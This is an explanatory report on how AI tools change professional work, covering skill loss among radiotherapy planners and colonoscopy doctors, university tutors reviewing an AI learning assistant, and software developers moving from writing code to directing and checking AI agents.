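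RadPlan, the researchers' pseudonym for a commercial product, produced an initial treatment plan, which staff could review and adjust. It therefore augmented the job as a whole but automated the step in which a planner works out what a good plan might look like.

### From faster planning to duller intuition

The early results pleased everyone, and one administrator called the numbers "gold". Planning took less time, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident.

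By about the third month, some clinicians had become uneasy. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now this happened less often. A physicist noticed that all the AI's suggestions had started to look right, even imperfect ones.

Ehsan and colleagues also report that several dosimetrists were exploring fewer alternatives. They watched one who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but who now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. This was not necessarily careless, since a good first draft leaves less to gain from another attempt, just as people have less reason to check an accurate tool. The researchers saw no errors as a result, and the plans remained acceptable.

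Staff were more careful with unusual cases. One senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. But less experienced staff sometimes trusted the tool even in complex cases, perhaps because they had made too few plans by hand to notice what was wrong.

By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at manual planning than a year earlier. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took RadPlan away. That is a problem for the hospital, but it doesn't prove she had lost skill. Faster planning had allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so she might have struggled with the new caseload even if she planned as well as ever.

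Towards the end of the year, staff worried more about what kind of job they would be left with. Those who had called RadPlan a "teammate" or "assistant" now feared becoming "button-pushers" or "AI babysitters". They mostly expected to keep their jobs but to find less meaning in them. In the terms of self-determination theory, they feared losing both autonomy and competence. Staff reported these feelings in interviews and workshops, and the researchers did not measure motivation with a questionnaire or track whether anyone put in less effort overall.

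### Did anyone lose skill?

The closest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch. They managed, but they took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. The paper gives no times and describes no earlier test under the same conditions. The exercise also involved only two people, working in front of colleagues, so it can't establish how much skill a department has lost.

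The study also had no comparison group of similar hospitals without the tool, so it is hard to separate the tool's effects from those of a growing caseload or other changes during the year. The interviewers' questions may have encouraged participants to notice decline, because they asked how sharp people's intuition felt and probed for signs such as quicker approvals. The paper also attributes quotes carelessly. It quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although it lists only 12, and it gives a physicist's code to someone just introduced as a dosimetrist.

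Still, the admissions deserve some weight, because specialists take pride in their expertise and have little to gain from telling researchers that they approve plans too quickly. The researchers also spent months earning the specialists' trust, so they may have heard things that staff would not put in a survey for management.

Patients may be better off with automated plans even if planners lose some skill. Cardenas argues this in his debate with Harms, saying that designers should minimise human intervention because manual plans vary too much in quality. He cites a study of 30 patients with head and neck cancer in which clinicians compared manual and automated plans without knowing which was which. They chose the automated plan for 29 patients, and automated plans took about half as much of the planner's time.

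Harms replies that automation should raise the minimum quality of plans without limiting how good they can get. In a breast cancer study he cites, 74% of AI-generated plans met all the clinical goals, and small manual adjustments raised this to 86%. Cardenas points out that most of the plans needed no adjustment. Both want experts to approve the final plan, so the main difficulty is keeping those experts able to fix the plans that do need adjustment if they rarely make one themselves.

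### Showing who decided what, when and why

Some staff complained that they accepted RadPlan's suggestions without knowing the reasons for them, and asked for a way to judge when to rely on it. Ehsan and colleagues added a layer to the interface that showed how co-workers had dealt with the suggestions, rather than an explanation of how the AI produced them. They call this social transparency.

The researchers brought rough designs to a workshop in month three. Staff marked which events the system should record, how it should display colleagues' reasons and where to put these without cluttering the planning screen. The finished layer sat beside the AI's dose predictions and listed who had done what, when and why.

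For example, an AI working from medical data may not account for a visa that limits how long a patient from abroad can stay for treatment. If a colleague changed an earlier plan because of a visa and recorded the reason, the next planner with a similar patient can see what the AI left out.

The researchers also tried to keep the layer from being used for surveillance. Only clinicians could see the logs, they could choose to hide names, and the hospital kept the data separate from performance metrics. Clinicians called the arrangement "safe enough". Without these limits, they might have stopped recording honest reasons, especially for decisions that later looked wrong.

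Staff said the layer helped them judge when to trust the AI and when to rely on their own expertise. Seeing colleagues overrule the AI made some realise they were approving plans too fast. Others said they learned from how their peers handled complex cases. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues correct the AI because "it also reassures me that I am still needed". These accounts suggest that the layer supported people's sense of competence, and perhaps relatedness too, since it let them see each other's thinking again.

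It is much less clear that the layer protected anyone's skill. Staff had been using it since about month five, yet dosimetrists reported in month nine that they had become slower. Reading why a colleague changed a plan is useful, but it doesn't give staff practice at making plans. The paper doesn't compare how often staff accepted bad plans or rejected good ones before and after the change, so it can't show that their decisions improved either. Some people may have started deferring to a respected colleague instead of the AI. Clinicians thought their habit of challenging each other would prevent this, but nobody tested whether it did.

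The logs also became useful in disputes with management. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed, and the team used its records to prevent a staff cut. Managers should want to know about such errors, but people whose jobs may depend on showing that the AI is wrong also have a reason to reject its good plans. In a later workshop, a dosimetrist said that documenting each rejection built "a case file for my own necessity". A hospital that uses such logs should therefore have someone check whether the rejections were justified.

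### Practice without AI

A few people had started protecting their skills on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without AI and compared it to "sharpening the blade". Another kept up a weekly session outlining organs by hand, which officially counted as quality assurance for the AI. A third planned to do a review without AI after approving three cases in a row without thinking.

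One physicist started a weekly bet. Before running RadPlan, the team tried to predict its output, and whoever came closest won a coffee from the others. This resembles cognitive forcing, since people had to think before seeing the AI's answer. In Buçinca's experiments people disliked that kind of extra step, but here the team had chosen it and made it a game. It could be an easy way to keep people thinking without making the work less pleasant, though predicting the AI's output is not quite the same as judging what the patient needs.

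Dosimetrists can practice without AI and still keep most of the time it saves. Suppose a dosimetrist makes ten plans a week, and each takes four hours by hand. If the tool saves 15%, each plan takes 3.4 hours and the week's planning falls from 40 hours to 34. Making one of the ten by hand adds back 36 minutes, so the dosimetrist keeps 5.4 of the six hours saved. If they are out of practice and the manual plan takes five hours, they keep 4.4.

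The main obstacle to manual practice may be getting permission. When a physicist argued for time to practise, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Only a minority of staff practised without AI, and the researchers did not test whether those who did kept more of their skill. No one knows whether one manual plan a week is enough, or whether it should be an easy or a difficult case. Difficult cases seem more useful, because staff are most likely to have to overrule the tool on them.

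### Warning signs, containment and recovery

Ehsan's team and the participants turned these ideas into a three-step framework. Staff look for early signs that people are relying too much on AI, interrupt the process when they find one, and then rebuild the skill. The table gives examples from two workshops, one with healthcare staff and one with software staff.

| Step | Radiotherapy | Software |
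|---|---|---|
| Notice a warning sign | Someone approves a borderline plan with one click | Someone accepts AI-written code without editing it |
| Contain the problem | A colleague reviews the plan without AI | Two people review the code without AI |
| Recover | Record the reasons and hold monthly planning drills | Record the decision and rewrite a piece of code by hand |

The framework also covers what the organisation should do. Participants wanted a list of tasks that nobody should automate, some of the hours that AI saves set aside for practice, and the right to overrule the AI without penalty. They also wanted the tool to flag uncertain cases and to lower its confidence where staff kept correcting it.

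The framework's evaluation was very limited. Seven healthcare workers who had not taken part in the main study and ten software workers made up realistic scenarios and discussed how they would apply the framework. They found it practical and liked having shared words for problems they had noticed separately. But nobody used it in real work, so the workshops can't show whether it prevents skill loss. Some participants doubted that teams would keep using it unless it became part of their existing reviews, and one engineer warned that it would fail if it became a formality.

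Quick approval is also an imperfect warning sign, since a good plan for a simple case may need little review. If a tool flagged every quick approval, people would probably learn to wait a few seconds before clicking. Better options would be to flag only borderline cases, as the healthcare group suggested, or to ask staff to re-plan a small random sample of cases without AI and compare the results.

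### A radiotherapy tool that staff welcomed

The reaction to RadPlan is not typical of all AI in radiotherapy. King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) reports on interviews with 32 professionals at five English cancer centres that used AI to outline healthy organs on scans. Planners need these outlines before they start, so that they know what to avoid. One clinical scientist said drawing them used to take half an hour to two hours per patient, while the AI produced a draft in five or ten minutes.

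Staff were overwhelmingly positive about the tool. They corrected its outlines and remained responsible for the treatment, and they spent the time saved on planning, research and more personal care. One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps." The tool also made basic mistakes, which reminded everyone why it needed an expert.

The most likely reason for the difference is that outlining was tedious, whereas the North American dosimetrists took much of their pride from planning. One of them asked designers to start with "the work that drains us, not the parts we value". However, people may be happy to give up a task that they still need to know how to do. The two studies addressed different questions, and the English interviews did not test whether staff could still outline organs well by hand. One of the North American oncologists was practising this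 every week to avoid losing the skill.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

A study of Polish doctors provides firmer data on how experts perform when they have to work without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. Researchers judge performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

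Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. From late 2021 the centres used an AI tool on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

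The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. This drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it, but they didn't measure any of these. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. This result fits a change in attention better than a loss of interest in the work.

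Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The study's researchers note that the centres with the highest rates fell the most, as would happen if those centres had started with a few unusually good months.

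The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps doctors were less attentive on all days and the AI partly made up for it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, which is another reason for caution.

### What happened in later studies

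Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

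| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors. Their rate stayed somewhat higher after they lost access to it, but that gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Some of these doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

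The Norwegian results are reassuring, but they don't refute the Polish ones. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a drop of about five percentage points. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors probably still knew how to find adenomas. Switching may have affected them as it did the office workers in the short writing experiments, who became bored, but nobody asked the doctors whether it had.

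A three-year Japanese study weakens that explanation, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues compared 4,712 patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. The doctors may have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the same study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size, so the tool may have distracted them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small and that such large tumours were unlikely to be missed, so the groups of patients probably differed.

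There is still little evidence that AI deskills medical experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Longer exposure could erode skills more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

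In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job. With AI detecting adenomas, a doctor might concentrate on inspecting the whole bowel. This is safe only if doctors can still manage when the AI fails, so the letter recommends scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that they designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

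Keeping separate records is sensible, but detecting a decline takes many cases. By a standard calculation, a clinic would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period for a good chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one. A group of centres could collect that many, but a single doctor could not do so every few months. Simulated cases with known answers would give each doctor quicker feedback without putting patients at risk.

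## University tutors: redesigning the job of checking an AI

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. For part of each week, the tutors read students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and commented on its behaviour, which is close to the "AI babysitter" role that some radiotherapy staff feared. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A redesigned interface gave them more choice and more contact with each other, but they still doubted that their comments mattered.

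### The SMART model of good work

The researchers judged the job by the SMART model, which Parker and Knight (2024) set out in *The SMART model of work design*. It groups the features of a job under five headings:

- Stimulating: the work is varied and gives people problems to solve.
- Mastery: people know what their role is and find out how well they are doing.
- Autonomous: people choose their methods and timing and make decisions.
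- Relational: people have support from colleagues, meet those who benefit from their work and can see that it matters to others.
- Tolerable: the workload is manageable, and the job doesn't make conflicting demands or disrupt life at home.

In a three-wave survey of 573 workers, each of the five factors predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or indirectly, for example through how meaningful people found their work. This evidence is correlational.

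Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had already applied the model to checking AI output. In four workshops, 12 people who had marked tests in psychology or computer science checked marks given by an OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some of them felt useless.

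How participants felt seemed to depend partly on which of the AI's mistakes they looked for. One looked for undeserved full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group tried to stop the AI from failing students unfairly and had a better time.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each mark, so that users wouldn't slip back into marking. The researchers combined these ideas with the SMART model into 12 points for designers to consider, such as letting people choose which cases to check and showing them what their interventions achieve. But a 20-minute exercise couldn't show how people would feel after doing such a job for weeks.

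### Comments that changed nothing

The eight tutors were advanced students who taught weekly sessions and marked exercises for a statistics course. The assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and say how the assistant should have behaved. The students had 2,493 interactions with it during the term, most of which the tutors did not review.

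The lecturer wanted to know how good the tutors' comments were and how they might alter the assistant's behaviour before letting them change it. That was a sensible way to protect students, but it meant the tutors' work had no effect on the assistant for about two months.

The researchers observed the tutors' weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave them four questionnaires. These recorded how the tutors felt and how they rated the job. The researchers did not measure how long reviews took, how much effort the tutors put in or how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The closest they came to behavioural evidence was that the tutors brought up the task less and less in their meetings.

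### What was wrong with the job

Tutors called the reviews "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", mainly because the conversations were so alike. One tutor, though, described pointing out the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", and others liked picking up ideas for their own teaching. But the tutors had taken the job to help students, and one complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

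In the first workshop, tutors complained most often that they couldn't see whether their comments helped. They were also unsure what to aim for. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. In terms of self-determination theory, the job gave tutors little chance to feel competent, because they had no clear standard to meet and couldn't see results.

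The tutors had little contact with students through the task because the conversations were anonymous, and at first they had no way to discuss cases with each other in the interface. This bothered them less than one would expect from the ratings, perhaps because they already had company through their teaching, which someone who checked AI output all day would not have.

Tutors had few complaints about their autonomy. They decided when to do the reviews and largely how to do them. An earlier experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this freedom is worth protecting. In it, 274 people watched videos of delivery drones and chose an action when one got into trouble. For some, an AI blocked every action except the right one. They made better decisions than people with more options, because they could only choose the right action, but they felt less autonomous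 and found the task less meaningful, and the gap widened over ten rounds. Giving people just two options avoided most of this loss.

The workload was also acceptable, though some tutors found long conversations tiring. They objected less to the time than to the possibility that the work was pointless.

### Six changes in week nine

After the first workshop, the researchers designed six changes and introduced them together in week nine. Five added features to the interface. For the sixth, the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions based on recurring themes in the tutors' comments, mainly telling it to explain less and give away less in its hints.

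| Change | What it was meant to improve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filter conversations, for example by length | Stimulation, autonomy, workload | Tutors valued choosing the more interesting ones |
| Share a conversation with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | Tutors used it for odd or funny cases and felt more of a community |
| Receive comments on one's reviews | Mastery | Welcome, but tutors wanted them sooner and more often |
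| Save a conversation for later | Autonomy, workload | Tutors said little about it, though one saved cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Send a message to the student | Contact with students | Students couldn't reply, but some tutors liked being able to correct a specific error |
| Revise the assistant using tutors' comments | Stimulation, mastery | The purpose became clearer, but tutors still doubted their effect |

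The filter worked by letting tutors avoid some of the dullest conversations. If those conversations also contain mistakes, the mistakes may be missed. An employer could let people choose most of their cases and assign the rest at random, so that personal preference doesn't determine which cases go unchecked.

Sharing conversations met an existing need, since tutors had already been passing anonymised examples around in private channels. The radiotherapy staff had also liked seeing how colleagues dealt with the AI's suggestions.

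Some tutors used the other features in ways nobody had planned. One wrote corrections for the AI in the box meant for messages to students, apparently because it let the tutor comment on a single message instead of the whole conversation. Tutors also asked for quicker ways to do routine reviews, such as a thumbs up or down, and for similar conversations to be grouped so that they could make a point once.

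### How much the changes helped

The ratings only partly support what tutors said in the workshops. Seven of the eight rated their mastery higher after the changes, and the other gave the same rating as before. Mastery ratings had not generally risen with practice in the preceding weeks, which makes it more likely that the changes helped. But seven tutors also rated the task as equally or less relational than before, despite praising the new contact with colleagues. The researchers suggest that having a little contact made tutors more aware of how little they had. That is possible, but the rating came from only two questions, and one was about whether the results of the task affected other people's lives, which sharing funny conversations would not change.

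The stimulation ratings are also hard to interpret. They showed no clear difference between teaching and reviewing, even though tutors complained constantly about repetition. Tutors rated whether the task required a lot of thought, a variety of skills and solving problems with no obvious answer. A task can meet all three criteria and still become boring when repeated many times.

With eight people and no comparison group, the study cannot measure how well any of the changes worked. All six were introduced at once, so the revised assistant may have made the new features look better, or the new features may have made the assistant look better. Tutors had only about three weeks with the changes, too short for the novelty to wear off, and their own coursework was getting heavier as the term ended. The researchers also sorted what tutors said under the five SMART headings, which made them likely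 to find problems of those kinds. The study is more useful as a detailed account of what can go wrong with a checking job than as a test of remedies.

### Giving corrections an effect

Faas and colleagues conclude that when a reviewer's corrections don't reach the system or the people it serves, the reviewer's missing sense of impact is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". Their results support this fairly well. Tutors' comments affected the assistant only through a revision of its instructions, which happened once. An interface can show reviewers the effect of their comments only after someone has acted on those comments.

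Experimental evidence suggests that people work less carefully when they know nobody will use the result. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people through an online marketplace to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that it was helping cancer researchers, gave a second group no reason, and told a third that its work would be thrown away. People who knew the purpose were more likely to label many images. Those whose work would be thrown away kept earning money by labelling about as many images as people who got no explanation, but they found about 7% fewer of the cells.

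That pattern would be especially harmful in a checking job, where a careless review looks the same as a careful one until something goes wrong. The comparison has limits, since these were strangers doing a few minutes of work for a few cents, and they knew their work was wasted, while the tutors only suspected it.

Corrections can also take effect immediately. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), 17 experienced teachers supervised an AI that tutored British schoolchildren in maths by chat. A teacher approved, edited or replaced each message before the child saw it. The teachers accepted 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged. Many of their edits slowed or cut short a line of questioning that was about to exasperate a child, and others made the tone more personal. These corrections added something the AI lacked, and they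 reached the child within moments.

In interviews, several of the teachers said they had learned new ways of teaching from the AI, and one had begun to feel disappointed when a session came without its drafts. But the system's developers ran the study, interviewed only five teachers, and did not measure motivation. The teachers were also still teaching, which the German tutors missed doing.

Approving every message would have been impractical for the statistics course because students could use the assistant at any hour. Approval can also become routine clicking, particularly when three in four messages need no change. Reviewing a sample afterwards takes much less time, but the organisation then has to create the link between a correction and its result.

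For the statistics course, this might have meant a short report every two weeks. Suppose 12 of the tutors' 80 comments concerned hints that gave away the answer. The lecturer could add an instruction about hints, then tell the tutors that the problem had fallen from 15% of sampled conversations to 6%. If the lecturer didn't want to try an untested change on students, the revised assistant could answer some old questions, and tutors could compare the old and new answers. Nobody has tested either arrangement, but both would show tutors how their comments had changed the assistant.

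Someone also has to decide what counts as a good answer. When tutors disagree about how much help a student should get, more practice or a better screen won't settle it. The researchers argue that the teaching team has to choose a standard and take responsibility for it, because otherwise whichever tutor opens the conversation will make the choice. Sharing cases can help people notice where they disagree.

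Two of the tutors' other wishes carry risks. Several valued learning from the assistant during reviews, but a tutor who learns from it how to explain statistics may come to judge it by its own habits, and so become worse at checking it. Tutors also wanted closer contact with students, but this would let them see who had written what, which could harm any students who were frank with the assistant because they didn't expect their tutor to know.

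### When there is more to check

Checking was a small part of these tutors' week, but it is becoming a larger part of many jobs. AI agents can produce work faster than people can properly review it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, lists reviewing agent-written code among their difficulties. Much of what people check will be acceptable, since workers use 66% of AI output as it is or with minor revisions, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*. A reviewer may therefore have to read a lot of adequate work to find the part that isn't, the same repetition that wore down the tutors.

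The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have real influence over the outcome. Other conditions they list for good oversight include motivation, time and clear responsibilities. By that standard, the tutors barely counted as overseers for the first two months, however carefully they read.

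Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop checking them closely. They argue that better interfaces alone can't solve this, and that employers should also rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding them for how many requests they approve. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these measures. Rotation seems the most promising for motivation, because teaching gave the tutors the contact with students that reviewing lacked. An employer who combined all the checking into one full-time job would take that contact away, and would need to give the person doing the job more say over how the system changes.

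## Software developers: from writing code to directing and checking it

Directing an AI and checking its work are becoming central to many software developers' jobs, and the AI has taken over coding that some of them loved. Most developers say AI makes them more productive, but they disagree about whether it makes the job better. Their estimates of the time it saves are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

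### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

The version of GitHub Copilot that companies tested in 2022 and 2023 worked like autocomplete. A developer started a line of code or described a function in a comment, and Copilot suggested what might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT could explain an error or write a longer passage, which the developer then pasted in. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex can produce a finished change, like a new page where customers can reset their passwords. It reads the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and returns the change for review.

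Open-source developers adopted agents throughout 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimates that Claude Code makes about 4% of all changes saved on GitHub, the main site for storing code. Research has lagged behind this shift. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviews all tested completion or chat tools. Most of the evidence on how developers feel about AI also comes from people who were still writing much of their code themselves.

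In Conffab's 2026 talk *Craft in the Time of Agents*, the software engineer Annie Vella describes three jobs developers might end up with. An "artisanal developer" writes code by hand, probably in a safety-critical or heavily regulated field. A "clerical coder" approves each morning whatever the agents wrote overnight. An "orchestrator" directs many agents, either by specifying exactly what the software should do or by building the tools and automatic checks that keep agents on course. Vella expects most developers to become orchestrators. Clerical coders and orchestrators could use the same agents, but orchestrators would make many more of the decisions.

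### The work developers wanted to keep

In July 2025, Microsoft developers answered open questions about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in each main part of their work and what they did not want it to handle. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 860 people. The table gives the most common request for each kind of work and the share of people who made it, among those who wrote a substantive answer.

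| Kind of work | Most common request | Share | What developers wanted to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Clean up ageing code | 50.1% of 353 | Major restructuring, and changes that need unwritten knowledge |
| Design and planning | Turn an agreed design into a work plan | 30.5% of 223 | The final design decision |
| Quality and risk | Write tests for changed code | 44.5% of 155 | Approving code and accepting risks |
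| Infrastructure | Gather evidence about alerts and failures | 40.6% of 101 | Changes to live systems |
| Documentation and collaboration | Keep documentation up to date | 45.9% of 157 | Mentoring and sensitive messages |

Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern bounded delegation. Developers wanted AI to take on the work around their craft, such as collecting logs or updating manuals, and leave the craft to them. They set limits even on some tasks they thought AI could plausibly do. AI could compare designs, but one developer wrote that it "should not settle the final decision" because people should be accountable for that. Another wanted it to point out problems in a colleague's code without approving or rejecting the code. Developers would let AI plan a new employee's reading and exercises, but they wanted a person to make the newcomer feel welcome.

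They also set four conditions for any tool that they would accept:

- Limits on authority: the AI stays within an agreed task and stops when it reaches a decision that needs human judgement.
- Provenance: the developer can trace each claim or proposed change to its source.
- Stated uncertainty: the AI flags missing evidence and low confidence instead of guessing.
- Least privilege: the AI has only the access it needs, so it might read a live system's logs without being able to change the system.

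Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated date-handling library in 40 files. To meet these conditions, the agent would propose a series of small changes and link each one to the existing code it was modeled on. If two of the files calculated customers' bills in a way that nobody had documented, the agent would leave them unchanged and ask the developer about them. It would have no access to the live billing system. The developer could then review the routine changes quickly and spend most of the time on the two files that need thought.

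Conditions like these slow an agent down. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers will work around a tool with too many restrictions, but they do not specify where to set the limits. A developer would probably accept more interruptions when changing a payment system than when building a prototype.

### How firm is the line?

These are stated preferences about tools the developers did not have, and the researchers acknowledge that people may ask for features they would not keep using. Microsoft sent the survey to 8,000 developers and about 15% responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. Three AI models sorted the answers into themes, although two researchers checked the themes against the answers.

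Choudhuri and colleagues argue that better models alone are unlikely to change which work developers want to keep. The developers' answers only partly support this. Many who wanted to keep design work also complained that AI invented facts or fell back on familiar patterns, and a better model could fix those problems. Reasons based on accountability should last longer, since a better model does not change who has to answer for a failure.

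Developers also disagree about what counts as craft. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites research in which developers most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to delegate it. It also cites research which found that developers express creativity partly through refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Yet one of the Microsoft developers who wanted AI to do the refactoring called it "almost always tedious". Assigning all refactoring to an agent would please that developer but take a favourite task from a colleague, so it seems better to let each developer choose.

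### From creation to verification

Developers spend only about a tenth of their day writing code, according to studies that Choudhuri and colleagues cite. The rest goes to work such as reviewing, testing, meetings and finding the cause of failures. A tool that halves the time spent writing code would therefore save 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. But if the developer uses the tool to produce more code, and the extra code takes 24 minutes to review, the developer saves no time and has replaced some writing with checking.

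Vella and Blincoe asked developers in 28 countries about such changes in October 2024 and again in April 2025, when Copilot and ChatGPT were still the most popular tools. All the participants used AI, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% said AI led them to spend less time writing code, and 2% said it led them to spend more. On average, participants reported spending more time on only one of six tasks, reviewing code, and the increase was slight.

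Over the six months, no single task changed by more than chance could explain. But when Vella and Blincoe compared creation (designing, writing and refactoring) with verification (reviewing, testing and debugging), they found a modest shift towards verification (P = 0.006). Participants also described telling the AI what to do, judging the result and correcting it, which fits neither group. Vella and Blincoe call this supervisory engineering work. It goes beyond reviewing because the developer also shapes the code before the AI writes it.

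Records of actual work are more mixed. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues in which core developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived and produced 19% less original code. Yet *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research, describes a study in which developers with Copilot moved towards coding and away from coordination for about two years. Both results could be right. The move towards coding was strongest among less experienced developers, and when they write more, their senior colleagues have more to review. In that case, a tool could make junior developers' jobs more creative and senior developers' jobs less so.

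### Does the new work feel better or worse?

In both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% of participants said that AI had made them more productive. But between the surveys, the share who said it had worsened at least one of flow (concentrating without interruption), mental effort and speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Flow was the most common complaint. One developer spent less time "in the zone" because they switched to something else while the AI produced code.

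Vella and Blincoe overstate this by calling it an erosion of developers' experience. Average ratings for flow and mental effort fell by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance, and both remained better than "about the same". Ratings for feedback clearly improved. The 27% also includes people who gave one bad rating and two good ones. The rise from 14% amounts to about 12 people, which is enough reason to keep asking developers about flow but doesn't prove a general decline.

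In a field study published in July 2026, professional developers were generally satisfied with AI, particularly for monotonous, repetitive tasks, but during heavy development work they felt the mental load came from interacting with the AI. They also benefited less when they combined automatic suggestions and chat within one task, so more kinds of help do not necessarily make the work easier.

DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found more favourable results on flow. Storer (2024), in *How gen AI affects the value of development work*, reports that developers who used AI more spent more time in flow, were more satisfied with their jobs and felt less burnt out. But they spent no less time on tedious work, and less time on work they considered valuable. Employers often promise the opposite, that AI will do the tedious work and leave people more time for the rest.

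The two findings on flow do not necessarily conflict. DORA compared heavy users with light users, who may have differed in other ways, while Vella and Blincoe followed the same users over time. Even in their study, most people did not think AI had harmed their flow.

It is harder to explain why people would be happier with less time on valuable work. AI may have shortened the valuable tasks, so that developers finished as many of them in fewer hours. Storer also interviewed ten developers, who gave five kinds of reason for finding work valuable: its effect on the world, recognition, pay, the worth of having the skill, and enjoyment. A developer who cares most about getting a product to users may be glad to spend less time writing it, but one who enjoys the writing loses some of that enjoyment. Storer advises employers to let developers who enjoy the writing do their favourite tasks without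 AI.

### Burnout and pressure to use AI

In December 2024, Storer did not know of any developer who had to use AI. Less than two years later, *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) quoted several who had to. One had to use it "so a metric can be reported" to management, whether or not it helped.

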